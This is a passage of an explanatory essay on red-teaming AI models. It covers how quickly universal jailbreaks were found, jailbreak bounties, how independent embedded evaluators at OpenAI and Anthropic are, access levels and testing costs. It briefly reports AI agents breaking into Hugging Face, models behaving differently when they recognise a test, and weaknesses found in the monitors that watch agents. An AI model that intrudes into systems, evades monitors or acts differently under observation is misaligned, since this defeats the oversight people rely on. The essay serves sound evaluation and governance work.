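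A few very good attackers also had a disproportionate effect on the results, so an hour of one person's work isn't equal to an hour of another's. The hospital can't know in advance who the best attackers will be, but it could find them through a large public contest and then invite them to a smaller exercise.

Different AI models share many flaws. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. They also tried a selection of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, on Claude Opus 4.5, and none worked. Successful attacks on a strong model are therefore worth trying on the hospital's chatbot, even if it uses a different model.

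### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Small teams of experts can find serious flaws much faster than one might expect from the bounty programme. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. It compared two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

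This looks like real progress, but each figure comes from a single search, and a different expert might have succeeded much sooner or given up after a month. If the time to find a universal jailbreak follows the discovery model, one result of seven hours is compatible with a true average between about two and 280 hours.

The progress is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's Xander Davies (2025), gives a figure of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An exercise that tested only the best-protected subject could make the whole system look much safer to a sponsor than it is.

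The time needed has not risen steadily in more recent tests. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because this test concerned cyberattacks and the earlier one concerned biology.

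The institute also tested GPT-5.6 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

A later test of GPT-5.6 Sol was more reassuring. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 that would cost an attacker less than an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models it tested differed by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's repairs before release may explain part of the difference from the institute's result, but the two organisations also used different people and methods. FAR.AI's finding is more useful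 than a claim that nobody broke the model, because it gives a limit to the search. It doesn't cover a criminal group with $50,000 to spend.

All the hours reported by the institute would fit easily into a four-week exercise. But its experts have practised on more than 30 advanced AI systems, unlike the hospital's emergency doctor and pharmacist. The hospital could therefore learn more about how well its chatbot resists deliberate attack from a few days of an expert's time than from several weeks of the doctor's and pharmacist's. The doctor and pharmacist would still be better at recognising a dangerous answer that nobody had tried to provoke.

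### Giving testers less time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it gave people to test new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays the claim that testers now had days instead of months. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the cuts affected both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper article, so they don't independently confirm its claims.

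The discovery model gives a rough idea of what such a cut could mean. Six people working full time on the hospital chatbot for six months would find about 97 of its 100 flaws, including seven of the ten rare ones. In one week they would find 71 flaws and probably none of the rare ones.

However, a long testing period does not always involve much work. The outside experts who tested GPT-4, for example, each spent at most a working week on it. OpenAI could fit the same number of hours into a week by using more people or, for some kinds of attack, automated attackers.

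Adding people to a short exercise can't make up for all the lost time. A scientist with another job may not be free that week, and engineers need time to repair a flaw before anyone can test the repair. Attackers also need time to learn from their failures. In Anthropic's public trial, 339 people worked in parallel, and nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day.

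## How independent are inside, hired and resident teams?

OpenAI could shorten its tests because the company that wants to release a model also decides how long people may test it. Most red teams work under some control of this kind. How much control they face depends on who chooses the team, who pays it, who sets its scope, what it may see and for how long, and who controls publication.

A team can be independent in one respect and not in another. A developer can't pressure an unpaid professor who tests its model by threatening to cut a fee. But if the developer picked the professor and edits the report, readers have little reason to trust that report more than the developer's own tests.

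The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of team. Contracts vary, most of all for resident evaluators.

| | Employees | Contractors | Public bodies | Resident evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | The developer | The developer | The public body | Their own organisation, often with the developer's approval |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The government | Often their own organisation, with computing from the developer |
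| Who sets the scope? | The developer | The developer | The public body, within what the developer supplies | Both sides, by negotiation |
| What may they see, and for how long? | Potentially almost everything, for years | What the contract allows, often for days or weeks | What the developer agrees to share, often for days or weeks | Some internal systems and records, for weeks or months |
| Who controls publication? | The developer | The developer | The public body, within its agreement | Their own organisation, subject to redactions |

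Employees have the least protection. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. All three had worked closely on an outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI apparently fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

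When contractors or outside laboratories test a system, the developer often controls what the public learns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI writes that it reports these groups' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, hire and pay their own staff. But they test under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so a developer can refuse them a model or supply it late. A government may also want its country's AI companies to do well.

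### Knowing more or speaking freely

Suppose the hospital's emergency doctor finds that the chatbot reassures people who are having heart attacks. She works for the hospital group, so she knows that only one nurse answers urgent messages on Sunday nights. She also knows that the medical director has promised the board a launch date, and that she will need the director's support for a new scanner in the spring. A hired security tester could recommend cancelling the launch and never see the director again, but he might not find out about the Sunday night staffing.

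The main argument for insiders is that they know more about the system. They can read the code, find out when somebody changed a filter and ask that person why. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, lists what outsiders can miss if they test only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become a resident evaluator at the time, so it was arguing for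 work that it wanted, but its argument is sound.

Inside testers' knowledge is less useful if they are afraid to act on it. An employee who wants to stop a release has to oppose colleagues who have spent months preparing it, and may reduce the value of her own shares. Her bosses may also pressure her, as some testers told Ren and colleagues. Insiders have a better chance when they report to someone outside the product's management, as the US Navy's submarine team did.

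Outside reviewers can be blunter than insiders. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research. In May it published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material, so METR knew more than an ordinary critic, but it couldn't make Anthropic change anything. An employee who privately persuades a manager may be able to delay a release even when published criticism would not.

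Outside testers also depend on the developer, which can refuse to share its next model if their findings embarrass it. People who favour inside teams worry most about flaws that no outsider could have found, and those who prefer outside teams worry about flaws that employees knew of and didn't report. The public rarely hears about either kind of flaw, so nobody can say which is more common. Resident evaluation is meant to address both problems.

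### What counts as access

A developer can truthfully say it has given testers "deep access" and still show them very little. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define access more precisely by dividing it into model access, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers. They may also get versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, or the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI has let some outside groups read the chain of thought directly.

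Grey-box access adds a limited view of how the model produces its answers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Testers may also be able to train the model further on their own data. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who sample 1,000 answers have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If they can see the probabilities, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. White-box access lets testers inspect and change the model's internal calculations, which can reveal behaviour that no prompt has triggered.

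The information can cover the training data, how the developer has set up the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of each. For test results, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Substantial disclosure would explain how the developer ran its tests, and comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

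Charnock and colleagues take their standard for evaluation time from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

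The paper combines the three parts into levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | More substantial | At least 20 business days | A model with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the evaluators' results |

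By this standard, the week that evaluators got for the two Claude models was too short even for the lowest level. More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. For instance, a back door (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) can be very hard to find with black-box access, even if testers have all the training data. Testers with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

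More access also carries risks for the developer. A skilled tester may be able to work out the model's size and structure from the probabilities alone. If somebody leaked the details of a safeguard, attackers could use them. A long evaluation takes up employees' time, and the model may change before it ends. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and a single employee who handles the evaluators' requests. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

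The paper's levels are based on published information, so some developers may have given more access than it records. The paper also deals with tests of dangerous capabilities, and its taxonomy has no category for access to people. Anyone checking whether a company follows its own safety rules needs to talk to its staff and read what they write to each other. Much of the later argument about OpenAI was about this.

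The hospital group rents its model, so it could not give its testers white-box access, but it could give them everything else, including the nurses' rota and the record of messages that the warning rule missed.

### Outside reviews from February to August 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. According to METR, the developers had no editorial control over the public report.

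METR assessed whole companies, not individual models, and intends to repeat the exercise periodically whether or not anyone is releasing a model. A developer therefore can't postpone it by keeping its best model private. But a company could use its right to approve facts to release those that support a reassuring conclusion and withhold those that complicate it. METR could then refuse to draw that conclusion, though readers would not learn exactly why.

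OpenAI had more control in June, when METR needed its approval to publish a review of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under that kind of condition, readers can't tell whether a published review is what the evaluators first wrote.

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out resident evaluation from 21 July to 11 August. According to the Singaporean news outlet CNA, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The trial included 16 weekdays, fewer than the 20 working days that the EU code recommends for testing a model.

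In that time, the evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed, although some earlier evaluations had allowed this. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

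The investigation of the Hugging Face incident that summer was even shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigation's three researchers at first had only two days at OpenAI. The company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising that OpenAI would do the same.

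Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic called this access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking for approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models work. METR may publicly dispute a redaction.

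These terms are unusually strong because METR may examine Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it can investigate whether the company does what it says. The agreement also sets out in advance what Anthropic can remove, so Anthropic can't easily treat an embarrassing finding as confidential. However, the comparison with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how much those teams see.

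### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a different task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. It also linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord.

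Apollo has the longest and most detailed of the four assignments. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

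Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but they also mean that Apollo can't rely on an employee's word alone to publish something the company would rather hide.

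METR is to look for bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. METR can set its own priorities within that round. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing and the workspace. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee of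 the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap because Apollo's main argument for placing evaluators inside a company was that some dangers appear during internal use, before release.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. In the taxonomy's terms, this is at least grey-box access, and possibly the deepest access any of the four will have. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but it isn't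 independent in the same sense as Transluce.

| Arrangement in 2026 | People and time | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four developers | February to March | Developers approved non-public facts but had no editorial control | METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | CNA |
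| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | No prior approval; limited redactions | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models | Transluce |

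Terms improved over the year, though not steadily. OpenAI's November agreements restored a right that evaluators lacked in its summer pilot, to tell readers what they were not allowed to say. The agreements also allowed more time. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them, compared with at most 32 for the two people in the summer pilot and 18 for the three who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

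### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The evaluators say OpenAI has not yet provided the access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI began it voluntarily, but points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to the limits on talking with staff. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read employees' Slack messages. Von Arx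 said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and a list that the company draws up is likely to leave out some of the people best able to do this.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the industry has no standards for resident evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the list. These are reasonable defences of a pilot, but they don't address the complaint that Altman had already promised more. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, recalled seeing outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

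The dispute became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He said he was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the company's decisions during talks.

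Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit is. But Apollo's task lends some support to Meinke's complaint. One of the claims Apollo has to assess is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers. A single bad example from one part of the training would disprove that claim, but Apollo would need to see much more to support it. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

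Before it signed the agreement, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that resident evaluation might achieve little without the necessary access, enough resources and real influence on decisions. Because it has the right to describe its own limits, Apollo has at least been able to complain in public while the work continues. METR and Redwood could not have done this about redactions in the summer.

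### Trade secrets

CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The fear is reasonable because METR examined four competing developers in early 2026, and by November it had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI's largest training run. Evaluators can keep every document confidential and still remember that a certain training method failed. Charnock and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and acknowledge that an evaluator could pass it on unintentionally.

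OpenAI's rules for its programme cover conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, told NPR that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company's view, then, is that the restrictions make it possible to give outsiders such valuable access.

A company can show evaluators a secret without letting them publish it. Anthropic's agreement with METR largely works this way. METR gets broad access inside the company and must leave a short list of things out of its reports. OpenAI restricts both what evaluators see and what they publish. Its agreement with Apollo also lets it withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risk or intellectual property, grounds that could cover almost any interesting document at an AI company. OpenAI's board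 committee gets Transluce's full report, so somebody other than the managers will at least be able to check whether the redactions protect secrets or reputations. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so its review can't replace a public account.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Supporters of resident evaluation often compare it to bank supervision. Some examiners spend long periods inside a large bank, reading its records and questioning its staff, and learn things the bank would never put in its annual report. Customers don't need to understand the bank's loans, because somebody with no stake in its profits has looked at them.

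The comparison fails on the first of the five questions, because a public supervisor chooses the bank's examiners and the law obliges the bank to open its books. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose all four of its evaluators and can end up approving their staff one by one. A developer that expected problems could pick a more lenient evaluator. It is encouraging that Anthropic gave METR a place inside the company five months after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, but that was still Anthropic's choice.

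Bank supervisors usually keep their examination reports confidential. They don't need to publish them, because they have the power to make a bank change its behaviour. METR and Apollo have no such power over a developer and influence it mainly by publishing, so a redaction reduces their influence more than it would reduce a bank examiner's.

Another criticism is that six people can't read everything. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work often missed important details or was overconfident.

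But a small team can learn a lot from a sample. If six people each read 100 transcripts a day for 85 working days, they would read 51,000. Suppose they drew these at random from everything OpenAI's models did over the period and found no misconduct. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of coverage, they could be 95% confident that misconduct occurred in fewer than about one transcript in 17,000. This assumes they would recognise misconduct when they saw it. They would also learn little about a single disastrous event.

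The calculation depends even more on the sample being random. If the developer selects the transcripts, the result applies only to those transcripts, however many people read them. Apollo's agreement gives it selected models and the training data relevant to its task, so Apollo will need to explain in its reports who made the selection. To estimate how common a behaviour is, two evaluators who can draw their own sample may be more useful than twenty who can't.

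### Does long residence bring capture back?

Resident evaluators eat lunch with the people they assess. After a year they will know which engineers are careful, and may stop checking those engineers' work. They may also come to share the company's view of what is practical. Military experience with this kind of capture suggests that it can happen to decent people who never decide to be lenient. A resident evaluator is more exposed to it than one who visits for a week.

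A team can depend on a company even if the company does not pay it. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access to models and free use of them. An organisation whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that own them. METR published at least six reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between October 2025 and November 2026, and its harsh verdict in May came in the middle of that series. METR does not seem to have become too lenient by then, but that was before it moved six people into Anthropic's offices.

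Evaluators can also end up judging work they helped to shape. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test its methods for training models not to deceive, and it now has to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages deception. The earlier work makes Apollo better at the job, but a very bad result could raise awkward questions about what that work missed.

OpenAI's short pilots reduce the danger of capture, but they also limit what evaluators can learn about the company. In six weeks, Transluce's staff will hardly have time to become too friendly with anyone, or to learn which questions employees avoid. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Separate visits may let evaluators build up knowledge without settling in, provided that the same organisation returns each time and keeps good records.

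METR could do something similar at Anthropic by replacing one or two of its six people every few months. The newcomers would have fewer friends in the building and would question odd procedures that everyone else accepts. But METR would still need Anthropic's permission to be there.

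## What does each arrangement cost?

Fees and prizes are often only a small part of what it costs to test an AI model. METR, for example, does not charge Anthropic for the six people it has placed in the company's offices, but those people could be doing other work, and Anthropic provides desks, computers and the time of the engineers who answer their questions.

In 2024 Ofcom found that no firm had disclosed the full operating cost of a red-team exercise, though a few had revealed how many people took part, how long they worked or what they earned per hour. Ofcom's examples include no yearly budget for a standing red team, so there is little evidence for comparing the costs of the two arrangements.

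### The staff time in one exercise

Ofcom estimated the staff time for a fictional red-team exercise on eating-disorder content, assuming that the social media service running it had never run one before. The team has one AI specialist, one specialist in this type of harm and ten technologists, who together work 143 days.

| Stage | People | Total days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 2 | 10 |
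| Setting objectives and scope | 2 | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 3 | 21 |
| Attacking the chatbot | 11 | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 3 | 30 |
| Writing the report | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 12 different people | 143 |

The AI specialist takes part in every stage and works 38 days. If the stages follow one another, the exercise therefore lasts nearly eight weeks, although the attacks take only one week. Exercises by Google's AI red team are similar in length, typically lasting between six weeks and three months, according to Ofcom.

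The hospital group has three months before its launch. If preparation, analysis and reporting took as long as in Ofcom's example, an exercise with four weeks of attacks would take almost eleven weeks in total. That would leave about two weeks for repairs, so a serious finding would probably delay the launch.

Ofcom leaves out computing costs because most services could use machines they already have. Its example needs at least four powerful AI chips, so a small company without them might pay more. The cost can rise tenfold or more if a model is too large to run on one computer. Testing also takes longer when a model produces sound or video, because somebody has to listen to or watch the output.

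Ofcom's estimate also excludes the cost of repairs, which depends on what the testers find. For the hospital, repairs could easily cost more than the exercise. If the testers showed that one nurse could not handle all the urgent messages on a Sunday night, the hospital might have to pay for a second nurse every weekend.

### Which costs recur

A permanent team avoids some of the work of setting up each exercise, but much of the other work recurs under both arrangements.

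| Cost | Temporary exercises | Permanent team |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and contracts | Every exercise | Once, then whenever someone leaves |
| Preparing access and test software | Mostly every exercise | Mostly once, with changes for new products |
| Attacking, judging and fixing | Every test | Every test |
| Delay to release | Includes the time to set up | Shorter, if the team is free |
| Protecting secrets | New people to vet each time | Fewer people, but with access for years |
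| Strain from disturbing material | Brief exposure, but support may end with the exercise | Repeated exposure |

In Ofcom's example, assembling the team takes only ten of the 143 days. A permanent team that could also reuse its objectives and scenarios would save 43 days, or 30%. It could reuse them when retesting an updated chatbot, but not when testing a very different product. Ofcom expects any service to spend less as it gains experience, so an organisation that repeats temporary exercises and keeps good notes should also save some of this time.

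Each additional tester is another person who could leak a secret or lose a password. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that members of an online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

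### What testers earn

The experts who tested GPT-4, in one of the best-known exercises in the field, apparently earned about $100 an hour, according to Ofcom. If 50 people each worked 10 to 40 hours, OpenAI paid them $50,000 to $200,000 in total. But Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies reward outside experts in such partnerships with prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities "rather than dollars". The two accounts are hard to reconcile.

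Anthropic paid much less for less specialised work. The 324 online workers who wrote its early collection of attacks earned between $15 and $20 an hour. Meta used 350 people, including about 20 employees, to test its Llama 2 model, but Ofcom gives no figure for their pay.

Companies publish prizes more readily, because they want to attract participants. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its two-month bounty programme and up to $25,000 in a later programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026 OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions from $25,000 to $50,000. The higher rewards may mean jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that companies want more people to look for them.

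The top reward is a poor guide to a contest's cost. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000 in its one-week public trial in 2025, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants worked an estimated 3,700 hours, so rewards averaged about $15 an hour, and nearly all participants earned nothing. At the $100 an hour apparently paid to the experts who tested GPT-4, the same hours would have cost $370,000. Participants in the two-month programme also spent thousands of hours on it, but nobody earned its top reward.

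Contest participants bear much of the cost themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the full reward only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI could decide whether to pay anything for a partial success. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Someone who spent 100 hours on the task and came second might have received no money and been unable to publish the work.

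Prize totals also omit the wages of the staff who vet applicants, run the contest, judge the reports and fix the flaws. If the contest runs all year, the organiser has to pay these wages all year. Anthropic now runs a continuing bounty programme and occasionally adds contests for safeguards it has not yet released, so it needs staff available to judge reports whenever they arrive.

### The strain on testers

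Red-teamers may have to read descriptions of child abuse or suicide and imagine committing a crime. Gillespie and colleagues argue that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. A tester who spends weeks writing as a harasser may start to feel guilty or think badly of himself, even though he is doing it to protect people. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the loss of identity that some undercover police officers experience.

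Few researchers have studied how red-teaming affects the people who do it. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who remove offensive posts from social media. Some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and several have sued their employers. Red-teamers see similar material, but nobody knows how often they suffer the same harm.

Employment conditions affect whether testers can avoid harmful material or get help. Employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task. Companies increasingly outsource this work, often overseas, to workers with less job security and weaker legal protection. Gillespie and colleagues add that non-disclosure agreements have stopped content moderators from speaking publicly about their working conditions.

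Offering therapy may not be enough. Some workers don't use it because they fear for their jobs or can't take time away from meeting their targets, so Gillespie and colleagues reject the idea that an event was safe because nobody used its on-call therapists. They consider support from coworkers one of the most effective protections. A permanent team can provide this more easily, if its members stay. People on a temporary team may go home after four weeks with nobody they are allowed to talk to about what they saw.

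The hospital's emergency doctor has probably learned to cope with descriptions of dying children. The interpreter may not have, so the medical director should budget for breaks during the exercise and support afterward.

### When a permanent team becomes cheaper

Suppose a permanent team costs F a year plus v for each test, while a temporary exercise costs p. If the organisation needs n tests a year, the permanent team costs F + vn and the temporary exercises cost pn. The permanent team is cheaper when:

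n > F / (p − v)

For the hospital chatbot, assume that a standing red team costs $600,000 a year plus $20,000 per test, and that each temporary exercise costs $120,000. These figures are invented. The standing team saves $100,000 on each test, so the two arrangements cost the same at six tests a year (600,000 / 100,000).

| Tests a year | Permanent team | Temporary exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $640,000 | $240,000 |
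| 6 | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| 12 | $840,000 | $1,440,000 |

A hospital that tests its chatbot twice a year would spend less on temporary teams than on a permanent one. If it runs a full test after every monthly update, a permanent team appears far cheaper.

However, the permanent team may not have time for 12 tests. If the $600,000 pays for four people who each work 230 days a year, they have 920 days in total, enough for only six tests of the size Ofcom describes. Six tests is also the break-even point, so the permanent team would never be cheaper than temporary teams unless it worked faster. If it saved 43 days per test by reusing its preparation, it could complete nine tests a year for $780,000, compared with $1,080,000 for nine temporary exercises.

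The opposite problem is idle time. With only two tests a year, the four people would spend less than a third of their time on the chatbot. They could spend the rest testing the hospital's other software, and then only part of their fixed cost should count toward the chatbot. If that part were a third, the break-even point would fall to two tests a year.

The rule also assumes that both teams do equally good work. Suppose a serious flaw would cost the hospital $5 million in compensation. If one team reduced the yearly chance of such a flaw by two percentage points more than the other, it would be worth an extra $100,000 a year. That is nearly the price of another exercise, but the hospital cannot reliably measure a two-point difference.

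Independence is even harder to price. Patients may not believe a reassuring report by the hospital's own staff, however careful the testing was. The hospital might then need to pay outsiders to repeat some of the work, which would erase the savings from using its own team.

### Sharing a red team

Small organisations may never need enough tests to justify a permanent team. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that red-teamers from several organisations form a professional community and work together on one well-defined kind of AI. Developers would share the cost, so smaller ones could use a better red team than they could afford alone, or have one for the first time.

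Suppose four hospital groups each need two tests a year and share the permanent team from the invented example. The eight tests would cost $760,000, or $190,000 per group, compared with $240,000 per group for two temporary exercises. With three groups, the two arrangements would cost the same. Sharing the team would also reduce its idle time, as long as the groups did not all want their tests in the same month.

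The main advantage may be knowledge, since a team that served several developers could recognise an attack that worked against all of them and warn non-members. Brundage and colleagues also hoped that closer cooperation would make it easier to share information about security incidents.

But competitors would have to trust the same people with their secrets. Brundage and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a field where pooling knowledge would be especially useful and especially difficult. They also warn that a shared team could make everyone's testing too similar and create a false sense of security. If all four hospital groups relied on a team that never tested messages in poor English, all four could miss the same flaw.

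Some sharing already happens without a formal community. Gillespie and colleagues describe small specialist firms that sell AI safety testing to companies without their own red teams. These firms can spread the cost of permanent staff over many clients, but they also need to make a profit. The UK and US government institutes test models from several developers, and Anthropic has encouraged more companies to work with them. Taxpayers fund the institutes' staff, but the institutes mostly test the most advanced models, so a hospital would still have to find someone to test its appointment calendar.

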